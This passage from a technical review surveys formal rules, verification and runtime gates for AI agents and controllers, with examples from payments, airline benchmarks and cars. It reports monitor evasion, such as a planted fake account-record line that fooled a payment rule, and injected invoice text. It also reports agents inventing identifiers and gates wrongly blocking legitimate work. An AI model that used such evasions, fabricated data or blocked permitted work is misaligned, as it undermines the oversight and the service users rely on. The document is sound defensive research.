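FORGE, the gate that tracks what influenced each action, uses a different kind of restricted language, Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues chose it partly because decision time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. This helps with individual decisions, but policies can still be hard to analyse, because no program can always decide whether one recursive Datalog program derives everything that another does. FORGE also lets policy authors call outside functions, including classifiers. A decision that uses these functions finishes only if they do, and is only as accurate as they are.

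Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, is much more restricted so that software can analyse its policies. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request based on who is asking, what they want to do, which resource they want to use, and other supplied facts. Cedar has no loops, so a tool can translate policies into logical formulas and give them to a solver. If someone edits a policy that protects thousands of accounts, for example, the solver can check whether the new version permits any request that the old one refused.

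Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. Enforcing the payments cap would require other software to add up the day's payments and supply the total with each request. The solver could prove that the policy refuses any payment that would take the supplied total above £500, but not that the other software had added correctly.

| Rule language | What it can express | Can software analyse every rule set? |
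|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Conditions on one request and the facts supplied with it | Yes |
| Ray's restricted language | Caps, rate limits and revocation over a whole history | Yes, it can decide whether a rule can fire |
| Recursive Datalog | Influence through any number of events | No, comparing two policies is undecidable |
| Rules with two counters that can fall | Any computation over the history | No, even whether a rule can fire is undecidable |

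For most payment systems, Ray's restricted language or Cedar with a separate record of totals seems the better choice. A language like FORGE's is worth the loss of analysis when the main danger is that untrusted data influences an action through a long chain of events.

### Proving statements about a trained network

Engineers can also analyse the learned component itself. This is possible in principle for a network of fixed size, but it can take an impractical amount of computing. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether a network obeys a rule is NP-complete for networks made of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Running the network quickly confirms whether a given input breaks the rule, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or show that there isn't one, for every network.

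The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Suppose a very small network sets a car's acceleration to

ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1),

and an engineer wants to prove that this never exceeds 1. Each unit is either on or off, which gives four combinations:

- If both are off, the output is 0.
- If only the first is on, *x* is between 0 and 1, and the output is *x*.
- If both are on, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.
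- The second cannot be on while the first is off, because *x* would have to be above 1 and below 0.

The output is therefore at most 1 for every input. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues still proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, because a solver can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, much as the fourth case is ruled out here.

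An NP-complete problem can therefore still be solvable in practice, but a solver that succeeds on one network may run out of time on another of the same size. Newer tools, which are compared each year in the VNN-COMP contest, can handle much larger image classifiers. They usually prove that small changes to one picture do not change how the network classifies it. Such a proof doesn't cover the other pictures the network will receive.

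### Building only from parts already proved

A network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs may not. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every program whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The payments cap shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever send more than £500. We could take any program, disable its payments, and add an instruction to send £1,000 when it finishes. The new program would break the cap if and only if the original one finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

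A gate avoids this problem because it checks the amount when the program tries to send money, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever send £1,000.

Gabriel Melo and colleagues gave another reply in 2025. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system for alignment, but point out that developers can instead build systems only from a finite set of operations that they have already proved acceptable. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt after finitely many steps.

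Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs and about restricted families of programs. In principle, someone could also test every input to a system that always halts and has finitely many possible inputs. This is impractical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs of 1,000 tokens.

The harder problem is that tools that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. Suppose a developer proves that each of two payment tools never sends a recipient more than £500 a day. An assistant with both tools can send the same recipient £1,000. A tool that reads medical records and a tool that e-mails the landlord may each be harmless alone, but an assistant with both could e-mail the records to the landlord. The approach works if every operation preserves the same condition on a shared record. For example, if both payment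 tools update one daily total for each recipient and reject any payment that would take it above £500, no sequence of calls can break the cap. The developer therefore has to prove that the combination is safe, as well as proving properties of each tool.

Trained networks are the hardest case for this approach. Engineers can prove that a chip adds and multiplies correctly and that a ReLU computes the right output, but networks built from these operations can approximate almost any function, including one that drives a vehicle into a wall. The weights determine which function a network computes, and proofs about the operations do not constrain the weights. Developers can apply the approach to the tools, the gate and the fallback controller, which people write as ordinary code. To apply it to the whole system, they would have to do without the trained network or replace it with a readable program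 that does the same job.

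## Whether the intended behaviour can be written as formal rules

Software can prove that a set of payment rules is consistent without showing that they are the rules the user wanted. Someone first has to turn an intention into formal rules, and this can go wrong in three ways:

- The intention may depend on a concept that nobody can define formally. "Brake for pedestrians" is clear to a driver, but a camera supplies only an array of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that picks out the arrays showing a pedestrian. "Harm" and "good advice" have no formula either.
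- Each rule may be precise while the list leaves something out. A cap of £500 a day per recipient still lets a thief with twenty accounts take £10,000 in a day.
- The author may translate the intention wrongly. "Don't spend more than £500 a day on tradesmen" could become a cap on each tradesman or a cap on all of them together. If the plumber and the electrician each charge £300, separate caps allow both payments, while a joint cap refuses one.

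These problems need different remedies. Translating every stated rule perfectly into formal terms would not reveal a missing rule, and a complete list of rules is useless if the system cannot measure what they refer to.

### Specifying what a camera sees

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues (2016) ask what the specification of a learned perception module would be. Good specifications are hard to write even for ordinary software, and perception adds another obstacle. Developers usually train a network to recognise pedestrians because they cannot write down how to do it.

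*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) identifies the grounding problem as the obstacle to writing the intended behaviour as formal rules. A logical formula needs names for objects and relations, such as "pedestrian" and "in front of", but no pixel or simple combination of pixels corresponds to either.

Engineers have verified the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which do not have this problem. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that the networks' inputs already have a meaning, such as the position of another aircraft, because sensors and radio links have extracted that information. An engineer can therefore write a rule about any intruder within a certain distance. Success with these networks is weak evidence that anyone could do the same for a network that takes camera images.

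*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) notes that researchers who verify image networks mostly avoid describing the scene and prove only that small changes to an image don't change the output. This property, called local robustness, doesn't require the output to be right. If a network mistakes a child for a shadow, a robustness proof shows that it makes the same mistake on every similar image.

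Engineers can work around the missing definition by training a second network and using it as the definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a network that recognises stop signs. Engineers can then try to prove that whenever this network detects a stop sign, the driving network slows the car. The paper suggests that regulators might one day supply such networks.

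*Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a network to draw the image for each arrangement of a scene, then tries to prove that the perception network recovers the right arrangement from the drawing. The proof can cover a range of positions, and therefore infinitely many images. If it fails, the method usually returns an image that the perception network gets wrong.

Both methods produce precise statements, but those statements rely on a trained network to define what counts as a stop sign or a scene. If the reference network misses signs covered in snow, the rule about stop signs doesn't apply to those images, and the proof can succeed even if the car drives past the signs without stopping.

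### Specifying the whole system instead

Seshia and colleagues recommend starting with the behaviour of the whole system and working back to what each component must do. For example, the rule that a car must stop before any obstacle can be written in terms of distance and speed, which have units, without referring to pixels.

Working backwards from the car's stopping distance gives a much narrower requirement for the perception network. At 20 metres per second, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If perception and brakes together take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the network has to report an obstacle by the time it is 35 metres away. If the network can overestimate distances by up to 2 metres, the car has to brake when the estimated distance is 37 metres.

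The calculation also shows which errors matter. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is harmless here because the car must stop for both. Missing someone 100 metres away is harmless if the network then detects them in time, but missing someone at 30 metres is not.

This seems the right approach for collisions. It doesn't prove that the network meets its narrower requirement, which still covers every image the camera might produce. But an override can now use a different sensor, such as radar, that measures distance without having to recognise objects. The car will also stop for some harmless objects, such as a large cardboard box.

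The approach helps less when the rule depends on meaning. A police officer's hand signal, for example, cannot be expressed as a distance. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the outcome that matters is the patient's health months later, which no part of the system measures.

### How well language models translate rules

Even when the concepts have formal definitions, someone has to write the rules, and few users know a formal language. Language models could translate for them, but on one benchmark models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of tasks correctly. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, largely because of this result.

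Both figures come from a single study, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024). *Planetarium* tested whether models could translate descriptions of simple tasks (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles) into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning software reads. The models received the list of possible actions and had to write the objects, the starting state and the goal.

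Software compared each translation with a correct reference version. It turned both into graphs of objects and facts, added the facts that each goal implied, and checked whether renaming the objects could make the graphs identical. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and a planner could solve the problem it had written in 94.4% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right task. The 34.2% came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers had trained on examples from the benchmark.

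In about 70% of cases, GPT-4o produced a problem that the planner could solve but that wasn't the one the user described. Suppose block A is on block B and the user wants B on A. If the model writes that both blocks are on the table, the planner will return a plan that starts by picking up B, with no sign of an error. That step is impossible because A is on top of B.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models misunderstand a task. Many of the errors came from adding object types that these versions of the tasks don't use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. The models are also more than two years old. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

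Newer results vary widely with the task. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, on 60 Planetarium problems and let it revise each answer up to twice. An answer passed if its syntax was valid, a planner could solve it and a language-model critic judged it faithful to the description. Half the answers passed, but only 26.7% were equivalent to the reference file. Showing the model one worked example raised these figures to 58.3% and 41.7%. On a second benchmark, where a program had generated the descriptions from the reference files, 84.2% of answers were equivalent without any example.

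The critic was not much help. When the researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. It had accepted three of seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of seventeen faithful ones. Runs with the stronger gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7 followed the same general pattern, with answers often passing the checks but matching the reference less consistently. (Some mismatches may be acceptable alternatives to the reference.)

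Models do far better when they only have to translate the goal of a planning task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 the actions and objects of a task and asked them to translate its goal into PDDL. Company employees wrote the 90 goals, more than half of which came from people with no experience of PDDL. The models translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

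Half of those goals, 45 in all, could not be expressed in the available vocabulary, and the correct answer was to say so. Each model still wrote a formula for two to four of them. This may be the worst kind of error for a safety rule. A user who asks the assistant not to pay "anyone who seems dodgy" might get a rule against paying anyone new, and wrongly believe that it also covers an old contact whose account a thief has taken over.

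The evidence therefore suggests that translation is fairly reliable when experts have already fixed the vocabulary and the user wants one rule. Asking the user about ambiguous wording also helps, and Dantas and colleagues describe several tools that do this for temporal logic. But they found no study of open-ended tasks in which translations got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Long policies are harder still. A model that translated each rule correctly 96% of the time, independently, would get every rule in an 88-rule policy right only about 3% of the time.

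### Turning a written policy into code

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) try to write intended behaviour as formal rules, using an 88-rule policy for an agent that works on medical records. Gemini 3 Pro reads the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy document, then writes rules in Amazon's Cedar language. Ordinary software looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second language model judges whether the rules match the original text's meaning, and the first model revises them until they pass.

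Earlier researchers hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules. Mondl and colleagues report that their generated policy covers more but do not say how many. They replayed recorded runs of the agent through this policy. It would have blocked 94% to 100% of the attacker-free runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

Mondl and colleagues count these blocks as violations that the 23 rules had missed, which assumes that the translation is correct. The paper gives no error rate for the translation, and a badly translated rule that blocked every change would produce the same figures. The count may still be right, since two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate which patient it means and to get confirmation before any change, and an agent working through a benchmark may have had nobody to ask. To measure the error rate, people would have to label a sample of runs using the original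 policy and compare their labels with Cedar's decisions.

The test also used a policy that GPT-5.2 had drafted for the earlier study, not a hospital's own, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle the ambiguities and unstated exceptions in rules that doctors wrote for one another.

### Checking the policy itself

Checking a long policy against a few short statements of what it should achieve is easier than rereading every rule. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents that run commands. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and observes what the command reads, writes and sends. The effects become permanent only if the policy allows them.

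Every file has a confidentiality label: public, internal, sensitive or secret. A copy takes the label of the original. The agent's context (the text the model has seen) also has a label, which rises to match the most confidential thing the agent has read.

The policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues wrote seven invariants, conditions that must hold no matter how many allowed actions the agent takes. For example, secret data must never enter the agent's context, and the agent must not be able to gain administrator privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. For each invariant, a language model tries to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks proofs and accepts only valid ones. If the invariant is false, the model looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it, and Lean confirms the counterexample.

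The core of the proof about secret data is short:

1. Assume that the context's label is at most "sensitive" at the start.
2. Tether has 11 kinds of action, and only two can raise this label: reading a file and receiving data from the network.
3. The policy denies both when the source is secret.
4. The label is therefore still at most "sensitive" after the next action, and by induction after any number of actions.

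If the author had forgotten the rule about the network, step 3 would fail, and receiving secret data from another computer would be a counterexample. The method can therefore find a gap in the policy that checking each rule separately would miss. Adding a permissive rule elsewhere cannot reopen the gap, because another Lean proof shows that no permission overrides a required denial.

Lean cannot check whether these are the right invariants. Suppose the invariant covered only labels, and a bug left copies of secret files labelled public. The agent could copy a secret file and read the copy, and the invariant would still hold because the context never acquired a secret label. Sistla and colleagues had to spot this gap themselves, and they closed it by also proving that data from a file that was secret at the start never reaches the context, even if labels later change. Someone also has to label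 the files correctly. If nobody marks a file of passwords as secret, all seven proofs remain valid and the agent can read the passwords.

A language model proposed versions of the policy, and the researchers tested each one on benchmark runs and against the invariants until one no longer blocked too much legitimate work. They point out that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

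### Verified code and weak specifications

A language model can also write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, a practice called "vericoding". In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dantas and colleagues cite a rate of 86% for DafnyPro, a 2026 tool, on a separate set of Dafny proofs. Newer models would probably do better than those of 2025.

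A valid proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so it is of little use if the specification leaves out the behaviour the developer wants. Suppose a developer wants a function that adds up today's payments to a recipient, but the specification requires only that the result is never negative. A function that always returns zero meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. A gate that relies on this function would let through any number of £500 payments, because it would treat each one as the first of the day.

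Specifications have failed in real verified software too. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, some of them in the specifications. Language models cannot yet reliably write better ones. On *VERINA* (2025), Ye and colleagues' benchmark of 189 programming tasks, the best model wrote specifications that accepted all the correct behaviour and ruled out the incorrect behaviour only about half the time.

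Developers can catch many weak specifications with little effort by testing them on wrong answers. If the payments so far come to £420, a good specification should reject an answer of zero, but this one accepts it. The test works only for wrong answers that someone thinks to try.

### Listing only the forbidden outcomes

Supporters of formal rules have a good reply to these difficulties, which is that safety only requires a list of a few outcomes that must never happen. It doesn't require a specification of everything people want, which is the highest grade in the guaranteed safe AI programme and may be out of reach. For example, a rule can require that a car always be able to stop in time without defining good driving.

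Tether's results support this reply. Its 24 rules do not define a good programmer, but they blocked all 344 attacks in which the system could observe and model every action. Claude Code's auto mode, a learned judge, caught 89.2% of the same attacks when given the same rules as text. However, Sistla and colleagues had refined their policy on benchmark runs, so the perfect score is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

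The reply is stronger if the rules limit resources instead of naming particular harms. A cap of £1,000 a day on total payments would stop the thief with twenty accounts from taking £10,000. It would also limit the daily loss from any other fraud or mistake that involves sending money, including those nobody has foreseen.

But some harms use nothing that the rules limit:

- The assistant pays a fake invoice for £480, which is within every cap.
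- The assistant never pays the rent, and the user loses their home. It has taken no forbidden action.
- The car brakes hard for a cardboard box, and a lorry hits it from behind. The rule about obstacles ahead still holds.
- A coding agent plants malicious code in a file that its task requires it to edit.

Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether cannot stop the last of these. Of the replayable runs outside Tether's scope, about 28% on one benchmark and 22% on the other could be judged only by reading the content of the agent's work. They conclude that no formal monitor can handle such runs.

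A designer could reverse the default and forbid everything that the rules do not explicitly permit. (Tether's benchmark policy allows whatever no rule forbids.) This is safer against unforeseen kinds of action, because an action that the rules' author never considered becomes a false block instead of a miss. But it would not prevent any of the four harms above, because the systems' jobs require permission to pay invoices, brake and edit code, and blocking more actions would not make a system pay the rent.

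The case for listing forbidden outcomes is therefore strong where harm requires a resource that the system can measure and the job needs only in limited amounts, such as money or network access, but weak where harmful and useful actions differ only in meaning. For the latter, Sistla and colleagues suggest a trusted language-model classifier that labels an action's effects in terms the formal rules can use. The guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

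## What hard constraints cost in completed tasks

A payments assistant that refuses every payment obeys all its safety rules and is useless. Real gates are less extreme, but they can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. A gate may refuse an acceptable action, or it may rightly refuse a forbidden one, after which the agent fails to find another way to finish the task. Gates can also help an agent complete a task by stopping a mistake that would have spoiled it.

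### Many violations stopped, few tasks completed safely

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 episodes on τ-bench, which preceded τ²-Bench and has the same airline and shop settings. They tested two fairly small open-weight models in three set-ups. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier, approving or rejecting each proposed action before it ran. Only one of these verifiers had the policy's safety rules in its instructions.

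A task counted as a success if the final records were correct, and as a safe success if an audit program also found no violation, such as changing a booking before checking the customer's identity. The table compares the simplest set-up with the verifier that had the rules.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
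| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that verifiers intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet safe success stayed under 5% in most settings. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and overall success hardly changed with one, so these results are not evidence that blocking stopped the agents from completing tasks. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the verifier set-ups used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

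After a block, the share of episodes that ended in success ranged from near zero to 21%, depending on the model and domain, but these agents seldom succeeded even without a block. Across all episodes with a verifier and no tool error, 18.7% of those with a rejection succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those without one. The near-zero result for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop is based on only three safety rejections.

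The 94% catch rate also seems to leave out most of the violations the audit found. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where the audit found made-up or unsupported identifiers in about 94% of episodes. In one episode, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system let it into an account. Verifiers rejected only slightly more than one proposal per episode on average. If they had caught 94% of everything the audit counted, far fewer episodes would have contained a violation.

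The design has two other limits. The verifier was itself a language model, so it could misjudge an action, and the system accepted the agent's last proposal after three refusals in a row. The second limit made little difference, because only 28 episodes had three refusals in a row, and treating them all as failures would have changed the outcome of one.

### Coded gates that raised success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, got a better result with four short programs. They tested them on the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

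Each gate reads the database and compares a proposed change with one policy rule. With all four gates in place, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. In a replication with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked action.

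| What the gate blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations that the policy does not allow | 161 | 161 |
| Changes to a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes that break the allowance rules | 42 | 2 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was right only 5% of the time, although it was ordinary code with no randomness. The cancellation gate probably produced most of the gain. In one task, a customer gives a false time to make a cancellation look permissible. The gate reads the real time from the database, so agents with it succeeded in all 16 attempts. Agents without it succeeded at most once in 16.

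A gate may lower task success even when its blocks are correct. Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a set of five. Success fell by 2 points without the cancellation gate but rose by 3 to 6 points when any one of the other four was removed, including the passenger gate, which had made no wrong blocks. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they are a good reason to test each gate separately before using it.

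With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the four gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 20.8 points. Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result. They also wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout, so the replication they did run rules out lucky seeds but not the possibility that the gates happen to suit these tasks. However, FORGE, a separately designed gate, also raised average success on the airline tasks, which makes a real effect more likely.

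### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference comes from the information available to each check. The cancellation gate looks up the fare, the booking time and the flights already taken. The verifier in the other study had to judge from text, and it sometimes confused the tools for checking a customer's identity, which were always allowed, with the tools for changing data. It also could not reliably tell whether an identifier came from the database or the model had invented it. Sah and colleagues themselves recommend replacing this judgement with code that searches earlier tool results for the identifier.

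Gates also help more when the tools don't already enforce the rules. In the shop, a forbidden cancellation already produces an error and changes nothing, so a gate adds little. When Reddy and colleagues added gates there, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, but they traced much of it to a bug that blocked corrected requests.

The two studies also measure success differently. Reddy and colleagues checked only the final records, so some of their successes might fail the audit that Sah and colleagues used. A gate that stops a wrong cancellation makes the final records more likely to be right, but it doesn't stop an agent from skipping an identity check.

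Finally, an agent has to do something useful after a refusal. In one of the airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly proposed actions that the gate blocked, and it failed all five attempts. The information in the refusal seems to matter a lot. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four small models whose proposed actions had become unsafe because the data had changed. No retry was acceptable. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the record had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy. Adding the current data reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a precondition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the failed condition reduced it to 1.6%.

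This favours gates that give reasons for their refusals, at least when the agent has made an honest mistake. It doesn't settle whether to give those reasons to an agent that an attacker controls.

### Refusing any change or only a dangerous one

A gate can also block too much because its rule is too crude. Suppose the user's account record changes after the assistant decides to pay but before the payment goes out. The user may have revoked access or merely updated a phone number. A gate that blocks the payment whenever the record has changed will block it in both cases, although the payment is wrong only if the user revoked access.

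Zheng and colleagues compared such rules on a real database, using 16 operations like restarting a job or granting someone a role. They tested each rule on the same 3,520 scripted attempts, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

| The gate refuses if | Harmless changes blocked | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
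| A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

All three rules blocked every unsafe action, so the cruder rules were no safer than the best one in this test. Even the best rule refused many attempts, because about 45% would have been unsafe without a gate. The exact rates depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose.

However, the precise rule protects only against dangers that its author listed. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval. The precise gate let all five through, while the two cruder gates stopped three of them. Blocking on any change therefore gives some protection against forgotten conditions, but it also blocks many harmless actions.

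### Label creep

Information-flow control has a similar problem, called label creep. Labels spread from the data an agent reads to everything it writes afterwards, and they can become more restrictive but never less so. If the payments assistant reads Anna's medical record to pay a hospital bill, its next message to the plumber also counts as medical, even if the message is only "thanks". The longer the task, the more actions the gate blocks.

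A designer might try to contain the labels by dividing work among several agents, so that only some of them see the sensitive data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how well this works, without running any language models. Each simulated task was a set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others and some of which introduced a "sensitive" label. An agent that received sensitive data, or merely passed it on to another agent, kept the label from then on. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

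Three design choices reduced the loss:

- **Direct connections.** If agents must communicate through a central coordinator, the coordinator picks up every label that passes through it. With five agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, this added about 5 percentage points to the loss compared with an ideal layout.
- **More agents.** Each agent then handles less of the task, so a label affects fewer calls. But connecting everyone directly takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor them all.
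- **Grouping sensitive tools.** Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the loss in every layout. For example, one agent could do all the reading of medical records.

No layout removed the loss. Part of the reason is that 4 sensitive calls out of 20 already count as a 20% loss by this measure, and any later call that needs their results adds to it. The measure probably overstates the harm in practice, since a gate may allow many calls that carry a sensitive label. But the simulation supports Gregory and colleagues' conclusion that a useful system also needs declassification, a controlled way to remove labels.

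### Giving the agent a way to recover

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a gate that looks for a permitted way forward whenever it refuses an action. They prove that if an agent's label is too restrictive for it to send something, no amount of further reading can fix this, because reading can only add restrictions. APPA therefore offers the agent other routes:

- It can ask an approved authority, such as a manager or a fixed rule, to allow this one action. The approval does not carry over to the next.
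- It can have a trusted program transform the data, for instance by removing personal details.
- It can complete a missing step first, such as logging a legal check before sending a contract.
- It can do the risky reading in a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch.

Suppose the payments assistant needs the amount from an untrusted invoice. It starts a child branch and specifies in advance that the answer must be a whole number from 1 to 500. The branch reads the invoice and returns 120, and the system discards everything else the branch saw. As with CaMeL, text planted in the invoice never reaches the main assistant, but it can still change the value to another permitted number, such as 480. Someone has to decide whether to trust the number, and that decision becomes part of the trusted base.

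Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes. Agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, which covers attacks such as false entries in an agent's memory, and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, a set of office tasks. Without enforcement, 30.0% to 39.5% of Bench-Corp episodes included a successful attack, and agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, only a few percentage points more than with enforcement.

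Most of that usefulness came from the recovery routes. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either case, so both reduced versions were as secure in the test as the full system.

These results may favor APPA, because Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's own mechanisms. The 1,320 episodes also repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence about new attacks than 1,320 distinct tasks would be. On AgentThreatBench, where others wrote the tasks, APPA did not always do better than other systems. Under ordinary prompts with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a version of Microsoft's FIDES, another information-flow system, completed 72.5% of tasks with one successful attack in 120 episodes, while APPA completed 64.2%. Even so, the comparison with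 and without recovery is good evidence that much of the drop in completed tasks usually blamed on information-flow control comes from leaving the agent stuck.

### False alarms on harmless runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often safety rules about the order of events, such as "no payment without earlier approval", raise false alarms. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. They then replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through MonPoly, a program that checks rules about the order and timing of events.

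The rules caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In banking, they caught 97.4% of the attacks but fired on 79.2% of the harmless runs, because both attacks and ordinary banking tasks involve moving money.

These figures probably overstate the false alarms in a real service. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule against payments without approval bans all payments. τ-bench requires agents to ask before they change anything, and in 52.5% of the recorded runs the user gave permission before the change. The study also counts alarms rather than failed tasks, and in practice an alarm could prompt the assistant to ask the user.

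Rules that use more of the history are more precise. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that fires only when the recipient does not appear in earlier account records. The change reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs, but the new rule also removed 75 alarms from 700 harmless banking runs across many models.

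An attacker could get around the new rule by planting a line that looked like an account record, which worked in 94% of the banking runs the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a record only if it answered a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the trick completely, with no additional false alarms and no loss of detection, so better security doesn't always make an agent less useful.

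### Performance lost to cautious overrides

The usual drawback of constraining a vehicle is lost speed. With *d* = 50 metres of clear road and braking of *b* = 8 metres per second squared, the car's stopping rule, *v*² ≤ 2*bd*, limits its speed to 28.3 metres per second. If the designers always assume a wet road and use *b* = 4, the limit falls to 20 metres per second. Halving the assumed braking always lowers the permitted speed by 29%, and on dry roads this reduction is unnecessary.

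*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot steered along a pavement by a learned controller. A conventional fallback took over if the robot was about to stray more than a metre from its path. This kept the robot safe but lowered its average speed, which Jäger and colleagues attribute partly to a safe set that was smaller than necessary. The fallback also had to keep control for at least 12.45 seconds each time, to prevent rapid switching. At the robot's top speed of 1 metre per second, one risky command could therefore put the fallback in charge for about 12 metres.

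One remedy is to set limits for each condition instead of using a single worst case for all of them. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute safe sets in advance for many conditions, and the robot combines the ones that match its current situation. It can also choose among several fallback controllers. Each decision at runtime takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. For the car, this would mean using *b* = 8 on dry roads and *b* = 4 on wet ones. The car could then drive faster on dry roads, but its safety would also depend on a sensor that detects whether the road is wet.

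## Whether the guarantee holds in the deployed system

Every safety guarantee in this field has the form "if these assumptions hold, then no forbidden output can take effect". One assumption might be that a wet-road sensor works. A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but engineers have to establish the assumptions separately by measuring brakes, testing sensors and tracing connections in the deployed system.

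Five assumptions recur in almost all the methods.

| Assumption | How it can fail in the car | How it can fail in the payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the system is accurate | The brakes are weaker than the check assumes | The bank executes a payment that the gate recorded as failed |
| Sensors and records are truthful | Fog makes the obstacle seem farther away | An attacker plants a false entry in the account history |
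| Every action passes through the check | A second computer can also command the engine | The assistant has another way to reach the bank |
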